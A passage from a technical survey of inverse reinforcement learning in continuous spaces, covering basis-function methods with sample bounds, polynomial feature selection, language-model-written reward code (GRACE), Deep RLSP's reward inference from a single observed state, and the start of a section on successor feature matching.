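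As an invented example, suppose the next state s′ has density ½(1 + sin πs′) after the action "right" and ½(1 − sin πs′) after "left", whatever the current state. Right usually leads to the right half of the interval. With φ₁ = 1/√2 and φ₂ = sin(πs), each action's matrix has only two nonzero entries. Z₁₁ is 1 for both actions, and Z₂₁ is 0.707 for right and −0.707 for left.

To estimate the coefficients Zᵢⱼ, the algorithm draws a state s uniformly, takes the action, observes s′ and records 2φᵢ(s′)φⱼ(s), where the 2 compensates for the uniform density of ½. The average of these numbers approaches Zᵢⱼ because the basis functions are orthonormal, so all the other terms in the series integrate to zero. The algorithm estimates the first k rows and columns and sets the rest to zero. If the discarded part is no larger than ε, then (8k²/ε²) log(2k²/δ) samples keep the total error below 2ε with probability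 1 − δ. The discarded part and the total error are both measured by the largest sum of absolute values in any row.

Smooth dynamics need fewer terms. In the trigonometric basis, a bound on a sixth-order derivative of the density makes the entries of Z shrink like 1/(i³j³), so k only has to grow as 1/√ε. Because a trigonometric series is periodic, this result also requires the density to join smoothly at the two ends of the interval.

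### Finding a reward by linear programming

The algorithm assumes the expert's policy is known exactly and labels the expert's action a₁ in every state. This relabelling is harmless when the set of states is finite, but on a continuum the relabelled densities jump wherever the expert switches actions, and the series then converges slowly.

Multiplying the matrices chains transitions together, so the advantage of a₁ over another action a is, apart from a factor γ,

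αᵀFₐφ(s), where Fₐ = Σᵣ γʳ (Z₁)ʳ (Z₁ − Zₐ).

Here Z₁ is the matrix for a₁. The expert's policy is strictly optimal exactly when this quantity is positive for every state and every other action. Because there are infinitely many states, the algorithm checks only a grid with a point within c of every state. It minimises Σ|αₖ| subject to αᵀFₐφ(s) ≥ 1 at each grid point, which is a linear program. Requiring at least 1 rules out constant rewards and leaves a margin for sampling errors and for changes between grid points. Minimising the sum of absolute values favours a reward with few terms.

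In the example, the advantage of "right" equals α₂, so the program returns R(s) = sin(πs). This reward is easy to interpret, since it is positive in the right half and highest at that half's midpoint. But any reward with a positive α₂ makes "right" optimal. One such reward is 1 everywhere in the right half and 0 in the left. Another adds to sin(πs) a large multiple of cos(πs), which neither action affects on average.

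Dexter and colleagues count a reward as correct if the expert's policy is strictly optimal under it. Their theorem therefore guarantees finding one such reward, chosen for its small coefficients, but not necessarily the expert's own.

### The guarantee and its conditions

The theorem uses three measures of difficulty. β is the largest margin by which any reward with Σ|αₖ| = 1 separates the expert's action from the others in every state. ρ bounds how fast the advantage changes with the state, and Δ bounds the row sums of |Z|. Apart from a minimum that rarely matters, the algorithm returns a correct reward with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples per action is at least

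512 k² log(2k²|A|/δ) / [ (β − cρ)² (½ − γΔ)⁴ ].

The grid must be fine enough that cρ < β, and the discarded part of each Z must be at most (β − cρ)(½ − γΔ)²/8. The theorem also requires Δ < 1/(2γ).

This last condition requires γ to be below ½ in any orthonormal basis that starts with a constant, whereas 0.99 is a common choice in robot control. The limit arises because probabilities integrate to 1, which forces Z₁₁ = 1 and makes Δ at least 1. The sample bound is loose. For the left–right example with γ = 0.3 and 95 per cent confidence, it requires about 7.4 million transitions per action, although only the sign of one coefficient matters.

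The synthetic experiment used random polynomial transition densities, three actions and γ = 0.7. At k = 5, 15 and 25, the matrix estimates needed fewer samples than the theoretical bound. The full algorithm's failure rate fell with increasing n/k², as the theorem predicts, and problems with a smaller β took many more samples. Δ was 1.45, about twice the limit of 0.71 for this discount factor, so the algorithm can succeed even when its guarantee does not apply. However, these problems had no true reward, because the experimenters generated the dynamics and declared one action to be the expert's. They could test only whether that action was optimal under the returned reward.

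In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) study problems where both the reward and the transitions are linear in known features. They prove that learning the whole set of rewards that fit the expert's behaviour still takes a number of expert samples proportional to the number of states. If the expert's policy is known in advance, the number of samples needed depends on the number of features instead. They also propose the easier task of judging how close to optimal the expert would be under a given reward. Their algorithm for this does not need the exact policy, and the number of samples it needs does not grow with the number of states.

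Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) work from recorded demonstrations and allow continuous actions in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*. They fit a cost (a negative reward) and a value function, both weighted sums of chosen basis functions, and check optimality at randomly drawn states and actions. If the dynamics and the policy are known exactly, an error of ε in these checks means the expert is within ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) of optimal, or 101ε at γ = 0.99. Like Dexter and colleagues, they need a simulator that can start from any state.

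Both methods scale poorly with the number of dimensions. A basis for several variables consists of products of one-variable functions, so five functions for each of the runner's seventeen state variables give 5¹⁷, or about 760 billion, features. The number of grid states to check also grows exponentially. Kamoutsi and colleagues find that the number of samples their method needs grows exponentially with the total number of state and action variables, which is 23 for the runner, and they recommend the method for small to medium-sized problems.

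Dexter and colleagues doubt that any general method can avoid this growth, since it also occurs with finite states. They prove an exception for dynamics that split into independent parts. Each part can then be solved separately and the rewards added up, so the growth is exponential only in the size of the largest part. A runner's joints push on one another through the torso, so its dynamics do not split this way.

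### Choosing among polynomials

A less ambitious approach is to build candidate features from only low powers of the state variables and keep a few of those candidates. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with every state variable, every square and every product of two variables. This gives d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates for d variables, or 170 for the runner.

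Matching the expectations of these features also matches the mean and covariance of the states the expert visits. The linear features give the mean E[s], the quadratic ones give E[ssᵀ], and the covariance is E[ssᵀ] − E[s]E[s]ᵀ. Very different behaviours can still have the same mean and covariance. For example, a joint that spends half its time at −1 and half at 1 has the same mean and variance as one that spends equal time at every angle between −1.73 and 1.73.

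The method chooses among the candidate features using the Boltzmann model, in which the log-probability of a trajectory is w·f(τ) plus a constant. A feature with a large weight should therefore tend to correlate with log-probability. The method estimates the density of states in the demonstrations by placing a small Gaussian bump on every recorded state and averaging the bumps. It then multiplies the densities along each trajectory, as if successive states were independent, and ranks each feature by how well its sum over a trajectory predicts the log of that product. Maximum-entropy IRL then fits weights for the highest-ranked features, training a new policy in the simulator at every update.

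This score measures how typical a trajectory is, which depends on common starting states and the laws of motion as well as the expert's preferences. If the expert keeps the torso perfectly upright in every demonstration, the method will miss uprightness, because a feature that never varies cannot correlate with anything.

The tests used three small control problems: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging a two-link arm above a given height. The table shows average returns under the true reward.

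| Features in the learned reward | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Hand-picked | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All quadratic candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Selected candidates | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| None (trained on the true reward) | −157 | 500 | −74 |

Selecting features helped most on CartPole, where the full set did badly. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise and chance correlations in the larger set caused this. On the other two tasks the returns were about equal, but the selected features brought the learner's states closer to the expert's. These results show that the learned rewards produce good behaviour, which they can do without matching the true reward. The true CartPole reward is 1 for every step until the pole falls, so a quadratic function of the state that keeps the pole up is a useful substitute for it.

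Later in 2024, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues extended the method to cubic terms and larger robots in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*. They estimated densities for pairs of consecutive states, which removes the independence assumption. They also added some poor trajectories with low scores to give the selection step some contrast with the expert. The learned rewards had 10 to 20 terms. Policies trained on them earned 73 to 81 per cent of the expert's return on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and slightly more than the expert on the four-legged Ant.

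HalfCheetah is the two-legged runner of the earlier examples, and its learned reward fits on three lines:

R = (1.59 − 0.03s₀ + 0.57s₁₁ − 0.06s₁₆ + 0.21s₀² + 0.21s₀s₁₁) s₈
+ (0.31s₁ − 0.38s₂ − 0.83s₀s₂) s₆
− 1.24s₉² + 1.03s₁₀²s₅ + 0.57s₁s₃.

Each variable is rescaled to mean zero and standard deviation one. The largest coefficient, 1.59, is on forward speed, s₈, which agrees with the true reward. Doubling the speed term raised the runner's average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the speed to 0.09, although speeds varied considerably within each condition.

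Other terms are harder to interpret. The true reward penalises torque, which the state does not contain. Baimukashev and colleagues read the negative coefficients on s₂ and s₁₆ as counterparts of this penalty. But s₂ is the angle of the rear thigh in the simulator's standard ordering, and the term −0.06s₁₆s₈ changes sign with s₁₆, so it cannot penalise effort in both directions. The term 1.03s₁₀²s₅ is more worrying because it rewards fast pitching when the front thigh is above its average angle. If the thigh is one standard deviation above, pitching at three standard deviations above the average rate adds 9.3 to the reward, while running one standard deviation faster adds about 1.6. The trained policy evidently did not exploit this, but one trained with a different body or a stronger optimiser might.

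The study compared the learned and true rewards directly and found that their returns had a correlation of 0.78 over 150 expert trajectories. This is better evidence of reward recovery than a high return alone, but it does not cover the unusual states that optimising the learned reward might lead to.

### A reward written by a language model

Code can express conditions and thresholds that a short polynomial cannot. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) uses a language model to write the reward as a Python function. The model writes an initial set of functions from expert and random trajectories. GRACE scores each function by how well it separates expert states from the others, using the classifier from adversarial IRL. It then gives the language model the states that a function scored wrongly so that the model can correct it, and keeps the best versions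 as in an evolutionary search. For the simulated robots, GRACE also trained a policy on the best reward, added that policy's trajectories to the non-expert examples, and repeated this ten times. Each robot took about 2,000 calls to the language model, which received no description of the environment.

The average returns below come from five runs each. GAIL is generative adversarial imitation learning, with the number of demonstrations in brackets.

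| Robot | True reward | GRACE, GPT-4o | GRACE, Qwen3-Coder | GAIL (10) | GAIL (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 1,902 | 2,056 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 790 | 1,982 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 3,871 | 5,521 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 4,772 | 6,521 |

GRACE did at least as well as GAIL on the first three robots, although its Walker results varied widely between runs. GAIL with 200 demonstrations did better on Humanoid, which has by far the largest state. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble reasoning about long lists of numbers. Adversarial IRL averaged 4,308 on Ant in this study, but −1,189 in the polynomial study, which used a different simulator. These baselines appear to depend heavily on the set-up, so beating them in one study is weak evidence that a method is better.

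The published Hopper reward is about thirty lines of additions and subtractions. The arithmetic is easy to follow with a little Python, but the state variables are numbered rather than named. The largest coefficient, 3, rewards positive values of feature 5. In the usual ordering of Hopper's state, feature 5 is forward speed, the main part of the true reward, and feature 0 is the height of the torso. But according to a comment in the code, expert values of feature 0 are typically negative, which is impossible for a height above the ground. Either the values were rescaled or the order is different, and it is unclear from the code which.

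The comments can also mislead readers about the sign of a reward term. One describes a "strong bonus" for negative values of features 0 and 1, but the line below it adds min(0, s₀) × 2, which lowers the reward when s₀ is negative. Together, the lines for feature 0 subtract 2 for each unit above zero and 2.5 for each unit below, so the reward is highest at zero and falls slightly faster over the negative values that the comment attributes to the expert.

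Most of the listing describes how expert states differ from learner states. The reason given in its comments for penalising six other features is that large positive values are a "learner indicator", and no comment mentions hopping, balance or distance. This follows from the method, since the language model works from statistics comparing the two groups and the score rewards separating them. Some differences, such as forward speed, are probably part of the task, but others may reflect the posture of one expert with one body, or the mistakes of one generation of learners. One could tell them apart by training a hopper with a longer leg on the same reward and checking which penalties hinder it.

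Code can describe a task much better when its variables have meaningful names. GRACE's reward for setting a timer on a phone extracts the requested time from the instruction and compares it with the digits on the screen. Readable code also lets a person spot omissions before training anything. For example, in a grid world where the agent had to open two doors in order, GRACE often produced rewards that ignored the order.

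### Inspection in high dimensions

Features become harder to inspect as the number of state variables grows, even for a robot without a camera. The runner's seventeen state variables give 1,139 monomials of degree three or less, from which the polynomial method kept twelve. A person can check those twelve but can hardly judge whether the method was right to discard the other 1,127. The selection depends on an estimated density over pairs of states, which has 34 dimensions. Under the standard theory of density estimation, halving the typical error in 34 dimensions takes about half a million times as much data.

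An 84-by-84-pixel image has about 25 million quadratic candidate features, and a reader can learn nothing about the scene from the product of two pixel brightnesses. Sapora and colleagues say a goal such as "navigate to the cat" is hard to program from raw images. They suggest letting the reward code call a trained object detector or include a small neural network. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest compressing images with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a short list of numbers, and selecting features from that list. With either change, a person could still read how the reward combines its features, but would have to run experiments to find out what the learned features measure.

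## Deep RLSP: inferring a reward from a single observed state

An autoencoder can supply features without anyone writing a formula or a list of candidates. Deep RLSP (Reward Learning by Simulating the Past) uses such features to infer a reward from only one or a few states, with no record of how the expert reached them. In *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) gave the method a single state of HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, balancing on its front leg, and the method learned to balance in roughly the same way.

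### What an unbroken vase reveals

The idea comes from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019). People have usually been acting in a place for some time before a robot arrives, so the state it finds already reflects what they want. In the paper's main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. A robot rewarded only for reaching the door walks over the vase. But Alice has been walking around the same room and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

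Suppose she has crossed the room five times, each time choosing between two equally short routes, one of which goes over the vase. The vase survives with probability 1/2⁵, or about 3 per cent, if she is indifferent to it, and almost certainly survives if she strongly dislikes breaking it. An intact vase is therefore about 32 times as likely if she dislikes breaking it. We can't infer whether she likes walking on the carpet, because the room would look the same either way.

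It also gives no information about a vase that Alice had no reason to go near. Shah and colleagues tested this case in a small grid world, and their robot broke the vase. When they ran the algorithm without Alice's starting position, its inference covered more possible pasts, including some in which her shortest route led over the vase, and the robot then avoided the vase.

This inference depends on knowing the dynamics. Someone may have swept a heap of leaves into the corner of a yard, or the wind may have blown it there, and only someone who knows how leaves move can tell which. Another of the grid worlds contained a toy train that ran around a track by itself. Shah and colleagues' algorithm put no weight on the train's position, because the train would have been moving whatever Alice wanted. A simpler method that penalised every change to the observed state immediately broke the train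 to stop it from moving.

Even when the dynamics are known perfectly, a state is incomplete evidence of what people want. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. It would be hard to infer from the mess how clean he wants the room to be. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did not put it there, so the method would not infer that preference.

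### The likelihood of a state

Write s₀ for the observed state, and count earlier steps as −1, −2 and so on, back to −T. Shah and colleagues assume that Alice was Boltzmann-rational with a linear reward w·φ(s). The probability of finding s₀ is then the total probability of all the pasts that end there:

p(s₀ | w) = Σ p(τ | w), over all trajectories τ that end in s₀.

Their algorithm, RLSP, adjusts w to make this probability as large as possible. The gradient is

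∇ log p(s₀ | w) = Σ p(τ | s₀, w) ∇ log p(τ | w).

Here ∇ log p(τ | w) is the maximum-entropy gradient we would use if Alice had demonstrated τ. RLSP therefore does ordinary IRL on every possible past and weights each one by its probability given the observed state and the current reward.

The inferred reward can produce good behaviour without being correct. In one grid world, the robot finds the toy train running and one of the original two batteries left. RLSP infers that Alice wants the train to run, but also that she dislikes batteries, because either preference would explain why one is gone. The robot still correctly puts the remaining battery in the train, but the inferred dislike of batteries could cause real damage in a house with many spares.

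The size of the weights is also uncertain. In the example with five crossings, a stronger dislike of broken vases always makes the intact vase more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum. Shah and colleagues use a Gaussian prior on the weights, which keeps the estimates finite. We can therefore infer from the intact vase that Alice dislikes broken vases, but the inferred strength of that dislike comes largely from the prior.

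The assumed length of the past matters too. If Alice had crossed the room only once, the intact vase would be twice as likely if she cared about it than if she didn't, instead of 32 times as likely. Overestimating the length does little harm with the vase, but it can hide a preference for doing something. If we assumed Alice had 100 steps to pick apples and she had picked only two, she would seem not to want them much.

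A robot that maximises only the inferred reward will tend to do nothing, because that reward usually favours the state Alice left behind. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, calls this a "status quo bias" and recommends combining the inferred reward with other information about preferences. In the 2019 experiments, Shah and colleagues added the inferred reward to an explicit reward for the task, such as reaching the door. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) presents a general framework that treats the initial state as one of many kinds of human feedback, including rewards and punishments. The robot interprets each kind as a choice the person made from a set of options.

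### Simulating backwards and forwards

RLSP sums over every possible past, which is feasible only in a small grid. Deep RLSP samples pasts instead, by starting from s₀ and working backwards. Because the process is Markov, the probability of a past splits into single steps:

p(τ | s₀, w) = Πₜ p(aₜ | sₜ₊₁, w) p(sₜ | aₜ, sₜ₊₁, w).

The first factor is an inverse policy, which predicts the action that led to a given state. The second is an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the state in which that action was taken. Alternating between them produces a trajectory that runs backward in time.

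Training begins with two steps that don't involve the observed state:

1. A variational autoencoder, which adds some noise to its encoding, learns 30 features φ from 100 episodes of random behaviour.
2. A second network learns the inverse dynamics from 1,000 episodes of random behaviour.

The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

3. Train a policy on the current reward w·φ(s), using a reinforcement learning algorithm that also rewards entropy.
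4. Train the inverse policy to predict this policy's actions from the states they lead to.
5. Simulate T steps backwards from s₀, 200 times, and average the feature counts.
6. Run the current policy forwards for T steps from the states where the backward trajectories ended, and average the feature counts again.
7. Change the weights in proportion to the backward counts minus the forward counts.

If there are several observed states, the algorithm averages their gradients.

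The update raises the weights of features that were probably present in the past and lowers the weights of those that the current reward would produce. Suppose the current reward favours breaking the vase. The vase might then be broken for six of ten steps in the forward trajectories, but for none in the backward ones because it is intact in s₀. With a step size of 0.01, the weight on "broken" falls by 0.06. The inverse models are meant to undo the forward ones, but the two sets of trajectories can still differ because only the backward trajectories have to pass through s₀.

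Errors in the inverse models build up over a long simulation, so Lindner and colleagues start with T = 1 and raise it by one whenever the gradient becomes small, or after ten updates at the latest. They found this gradual increase crucial. They stopped at T = 10 because continuing to T = 30 gave worse results. Ten steps are only half a second in HalfCheetah, so the method reconstructs a very short history.

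The value of T matters less here than in the 2019 algorithm, because the inverse models learn from many kinds of trajectories, not only those that began in a known starting state T steps earlier. This loses some information about the starting state. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Alice leaving San Francisco airport. The flight she probably took depends on whether she started in New York or Tokyo. Without information about the start, a past in which nothing happened can also be consistent with a policy that does nothing. They did not encounter this problem in their experiments, and giving more weight to backward trajectories that ended near a plausible starting state made little overall difference.

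### Unknown dynamics with a simulator

Deep RLSP relies heavily on a simulator, although it does not use the equations of motion. It trains the policy and runs all the forward trajectories in the simulator. These trajectories begin where the backward simulation ended, so the simulator must be able to start from arbitrary states, as in Dexter and colleagues' method.

The algorithm also uses the simulator to correct its training data. It trains the inverse policy on stored simulated trajectories, but the backward trajectories may contain physically impossible transitions. For each stored state and action, it therefore resets the simulator to that state, takes the action and records the resulting next state, a procedure that is also impossible with a physical robot.

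Lindner and colleagues also tried replacing the simulator with a learned forward model, but the resulting reward and policy worked inside the learned model and not in the actual environment. In a companion article, *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, Lindner and Shah (2021) wrote that their simple approach to learning the features and models was unlikely to work for much larger environments or real robots. They hoped better learned models would change this.

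### A correction that does not average out

Subtracting forward from backward feature counts leaves out part of the exact gradient. For a trajectory τ, the missing part is

Σₜ ( E[F(s′ₜ₊₁)] − F(sₜ₊₁) ).

F(s) is the expected total of each feature when the policy runs from state s until time 0. State sₜ₊₁ followed action aₜ, and s′ₜ₊₁ is a random draw from the states that could have followed it. This term removes the effect of luck, since Alice chose her action without knowing which state would follow. Lindner and colleagues drop it because it takes a lot of computation and, they write, is zero in expectation.

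This term averages to zero over ordinary demonstrations, in which each next state follows the true transition probabilities. But Deep RLSP considers only pasts that end in s₀, and next states that lead to s₀ are over-represented in those pasts, so the term need not average to zero.

To see how this can go wrong, suppose each day is sunny with probability ½ whatever anyone does, and the number of sunny days is a feature. In a large set of one-day demonstrations, half the days contribute 1 − ½ to the gradient and half contribute 0 − ½, so the total is zero. But a robot that arrives on a sunny day has only that day to learn from. All its backward trajectories end in sunshine, compared with half of its forward ones, so every update adds ½ times the step size to the weight on sunshine. The weight keeps growing, because no policy can make the forward trajectories sunnier. Adding the missing term,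 ½ − 1 = −½, would make the gradient zero, which is correct because the weather doesn't depend on what Alice wants.

Without the correction, the method can mistake the results of chance for the results of preference, even though it simulates the past to tell them apart. Shah and colleagues derived the exact gradient in 2019 because the usual approximation was not good enough for their purposes.

With deterministic dynamics, only one next state is possible, so the term is exactly zero for every trajectory. Lindner and colleagues describe the dynamics of their simulated robots as "almost deterministic", so dropping the term probably had little effect on their results. Dropping it could matter a great deal in a house with pets and other people.

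### Why the reward stays linear

Lindner and colleagues fix the features in advance and use the observed state only to choose the 30 weights. A neural network could in principle learn the whole reward, including its features, from the same gradient, but they argue that this would fail because a single state contains too little information to determine which features matter. The network could assign a reward of 1 to s₀ and 0 to every other state, which would account for the observation but give no useful guidance about states even slightly different from s₀.

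The autoencoder has no information about the task either. It learns to reconstruct states that a randomly moving robot visits. It has thirty features and HalfCheetah has seventeen state variables, so it does not have to compress anything. Lindner and colleagues also reduced the penalty on the encoding to a thousandth of its usual strength, which made the reconstructions much more accurate. The features are probably best understood as a nonlinear re-encoding of the whole state. The encoding is therefore less likely to omit something important, but it can contain quantities that are not weighted sums of the features.

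In the grid worlds, Lindner and colleagues used the hand-written features from 2019 instead of learning them, because nothing in an autoencoder's training would single out the purple door from the many other locations. With these features, Deep RLSP produced the same behaviour as the exact algorithm in all the environments. These tests support the sampling of pasts but provide no evidence about learned features.

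The inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a moving cart, shows another limit of random data. Under random actions the pole falls almost immediately, so the inverse dynamics model never learns what happens near the upright position. For this task Lindner and colleagues added episodes in which an expert balanced the pole. The algorithm could not tell which episodes came from the expert, but it was now learning from expert behaviour as well as random behaviour and a few states.

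### Running, hopping and balancing a pole

The main experiments, published in 2021, test whether the inferred reward leads to good behaviour. Lindner and colleagues first trained a policy on the true reward and sampled 1, 10 or 50 states from its trajectories. They used Deep RLSP to infer a reward from these states, then trained a policy on that reward for much longer and measured this policy's return under the true reward.

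The Deep RLSP paper compares its method with a much simpler one, AverageFeatures, which uses the same autoencoder but ignores the past. AverageFeatures averages the features of the observed states, scales the result to length one and uses it as the reward weights w. The paper also tests the adversarial imitation method GAIL, giving it a full transition, including the action, for each state that Deep RLSP received.

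Each entry below gives the average return over three runs with 1, 10 and 50 states, in that order.

| Task | Policy trained on true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 303 / 335 / 339 | 6 / 3 / 6 | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Cheetah, forward | 13,236 | 4,591 / 6,917 / 6,078 | 6,466 / 6,245 / 4,504 | −288 / −296 / −54 |
| Cheetah, backward | 13,361 | 5,730 / 7,917 / 7,588 | 12,443 / 12,829 / 11,616 | −335 / −283 / 2,113 |
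| Hopper, episode ends at a fall | 3,274 | 68 / 47 / 72 | 99 / 159 / 65 | 991 / 813 / 501 |
| Hopper, fall penalised instead | 3,363 | 1,850 / 2,998 / 1,667 | 2,537 / 3,103 / 2,078 | 990 / 784 / 508 |

For running forwards, Deep RLSP with ten states reached 52 per cent of the return of the policy trained on the true reward. This is impressive for so little data, but AverageFeatures did about as well, given its standard error of 2,352. For running backwards, AverageFeatures did far better than Deep RLSP and reached 96 per cent of the true-reward policy's return.

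The state of these robots includes velocities, so a single state of a running cheetah shows how fast it is going and in which direction. AverageFeatures rewards a state for having features that point the same way as those observed, and gives more reward for larger features in that direction. If some combination of features increases with speed, the reward will favour running as fast as possible, which is nearly what the true reward does. The features and the recorded velocities are therefore enough to explain good running, so the cheetah's returns are not evidence that simulating the past helps.

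AverageFeatures fails when the expert acts to keep a feature at zero. In the grid worlds, one feature counts broken vases, and it is zero in the observed state, so AverageFeatures gives it no weight and the robot breaks the vase. Lindner and colleagues note that counting unbroken vases instead would probably solve the problem. Deep RLSP avoids breaking the vase with either feature because it compares the past with what would otherwise have happened. A similar problem may explain the pendulum results, since an upright pole has an angle and a velocity of about zero. However, the autoencoder's features are nonlinear, so the analogy is only approximate.

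Deep RLSP balanced the pendulum's pole less reliably than GAIL, which succeeded in every run. Deep RLSP's returns average about 300, but this is misleading because the standard errors are nearly as large as the averages. With three runs and no negative returns, this is possible only if one run earned almost all the return. So for each number of states, one run appears to have balanced the pole for most or all of the episode, while the other two dropped it almost at once.

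In Hopper, the result depends on whether a fall ends the episode. In videos, the Deep RLSP policies hopped but tended to fall forward, which normally ends the episode. GAIL's policies stood still or fell slowly. Hopper's standard reward includes one point per step for staying up, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so GAIL's return of 991 is about what a robot would get by standing still. Lindner and colleagues then evaluated the same policies in a version that penalised falling but let the episode continue. Deep RLSP's return with ten states rose from 47 to 2,998, while GAIL's hardly changed. Neither version measures hopping alone, because the first rewards GAIL for standing still and the second lets a robot keep collecting reward after a fall.

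### Balancing and jumping

Lindner and colleagues also tested behaviours for which nobody had written a reward. On HalfCheetah, they ran an algorithm that discovers varied skills without supervision, and they kept the two skills that were not forms of running. In one, the robot balances on its front leg and moves slowly forward, and in the other it advances in big leaps.

Deep RLSP learned from a single state to balance on the front leg and move forward in small jumps, but it was more erratic than the original and sometimes dropped back onto both feet or fell on its back. Lindner and colleagues suspect the ten-step horizon is the cause, because a policy can match half a second of balancing and still be unstable over a longer period. GAIL also learned to balance from one transition, but it used the leg and head together and moved forward very little. It did not balance at all with 10 or 50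 transitions.

Jumping took more data than balancing. The policy Deep RLSP learned hopped erratically with one state, made slightly bigger jumps with ten and came fairly close to the original with 50. A cheetah in mid-air at high speed could be in the middle of many movements. The balancing state is more informative because its low joint velocities make it unlikely that the robot is halfway through a flip.

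AverageFeatures produced nothing like either skill, so simulating the past does seem to matter here. But this evidence comes from watching videos of two skills. Lindner and colleagues also tried to measure similarity by training a classifier to tell each learned policy from the original, assuming that similar policies would be harder to distinguish. They rejected the measure because the classifier's learning curves differed little, even for policies that were obviously wrong in the videos.

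The videos show the policies that Deep RLSP trained while it was adjusting the reward. When Lindner and colleagues trained new policies for longer on the final rewards, the results were clearly worse. The jumping robot moved very erratically, and the balancing robot tended to fall over or do forward flips. The rewards produced good behaviour only under weak optimisation, so Deep RLSP had reproduced the skills without recovering a reward that specified them. In preliminary experiments, training the policy for longer between weight updates reduced the problem, but this took too much compute to test properly.

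A flawed reward matters less in these experiments because the expert and the learner have the same body, so the learner can use the inferred policy directly. A household robot on wheels can't move like a person, so it would have to rely on the reward. Several people would also usually have shaped the state it observes, whereas Deep RLSP assumes only one person did.

### Later uses of the idea

Later work has mostly kept the idea of learning from a state but changed what the algorithm infers. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) infer from a single snapshot which of several listed goals someone is pursuing. In one test, a fire alarm interrupts a person who is spelling a word with six lettered blocks. From the blocks on the table, the algorithm infers the intended word and which blocks the person touched.

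Like Deep RLSP, it samples paths backwards from the observed state, but it reweights them to correct for how they were sampled. A random stopping rule replaces the fixed horizon, and the snapshot can come from any point along the path. These changes make the estimate of each goal's likelihood unbiased. Ten samples per goal gave results comparable to those of an earlier method that needed more than 300,000 in a small grid world. The inferences also correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 people.

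The correction requires the probability of each transition, which Deep RLSP does not have. Chandra and colleagues also list the possible goals in advance, so they do not need to learn features. They aimed to model human intuition and ran most of their tests in small discrete worlds.

*Backward Learning for Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2023) also uses backward simulation, but the goal is given, so there is no preference to infer. The method learns a model that runs back in time from the goal state, finds short paths among the resulting trajectories and trains a policy to imitate them.

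Research on tidying robots is closer to the original household example. *ConSOR* (2023) takes a partly arranged set of objects and predicts where the remaining ones belong, without asking the user for a goal. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, collected arrangements from 72 people for places such as fridges, pantries and bathroom cabinets. They found that methods using both the current arrangement and the same person's earlier ones did better than methods using only one of the two.

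A single arrangement does not reveal all of a person's preferences. If all the mugs are on the left shelf, their owner may want them there or may only want them together. Another arrangement by the same person, with the mugs together on the right, can show that they only want them together. Ramachandruni and Chernova use a language model to summarise such habits and place new objects accordingly. Their method does not simulate the past or infer a numerical reward, and it relies on the language model's general knowledge of how people store things.

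In continuous control, some recent systems also turn a single state into a task, using features that they learn from the dynamics and not by reconstruction. *CrossBFM* (2026), a study of humanoid robots with different bodies, describes one such approach, known as forward-backward representations. It learns features B(s) and a family of policies, each selected by a vector z. For a reward r, the appropriate vector is

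z = E[ B(s) r(s) ],

averaged over a fixed distribution of states. The corresponding policy is then available without further training. If the reward is concentrated on one state, z points in the direction of that state's features. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) uses vectors of this kind, z = B(s), for about half of its training tasks.

This resembles AverageFeatures, which also uses the features of an observed state as the task vector. But the underlying reward values only a single state, which Lindner and colleagues wanted to avoid. Such a reward works for reaching a chosen pose. Given a room with an intact vase, however, it would also treat the toy train's position as part of the goal, because it does not distinguish which parts of the state resulted from Alice's actions.

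## Successor feature matching: imitating one demonstration with learned features

Deep RLSP has to simulate the past because it starts from a single state. With a recorded demonstration, we can add up the expert's features along it, but we still don't know which features the learner's own policy will produce. In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) estimate those features from experience and train the policy to bring them closer to the expert's. Their method learns its own features and can imitate an expert from one demonstration without knowing the expert's actions. It produces a policy but no lasting reward function.

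### The adversarial game it replaces

Many deep IRL methods take the form of a game. One network, the adversary, searches for the reward under which the expert beats the learner by the widest margin. Another network, the policy, trains to maximise that reward:

min over π, max over r of ( return of expert under r − return of π under r ).

In GAIL, the classifier is the adversary. The game does not require knowing the dynamics, because the demonstrations give the expert's return under any proposed reward, and running the policy gives the learner's return. It also works without the expert's actions if the adversary compares transitions from one state to the next. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) extends this version to robots whose bodies differ from the demonstrator's by reducing the influence of transitions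 that the robot cannot perform.

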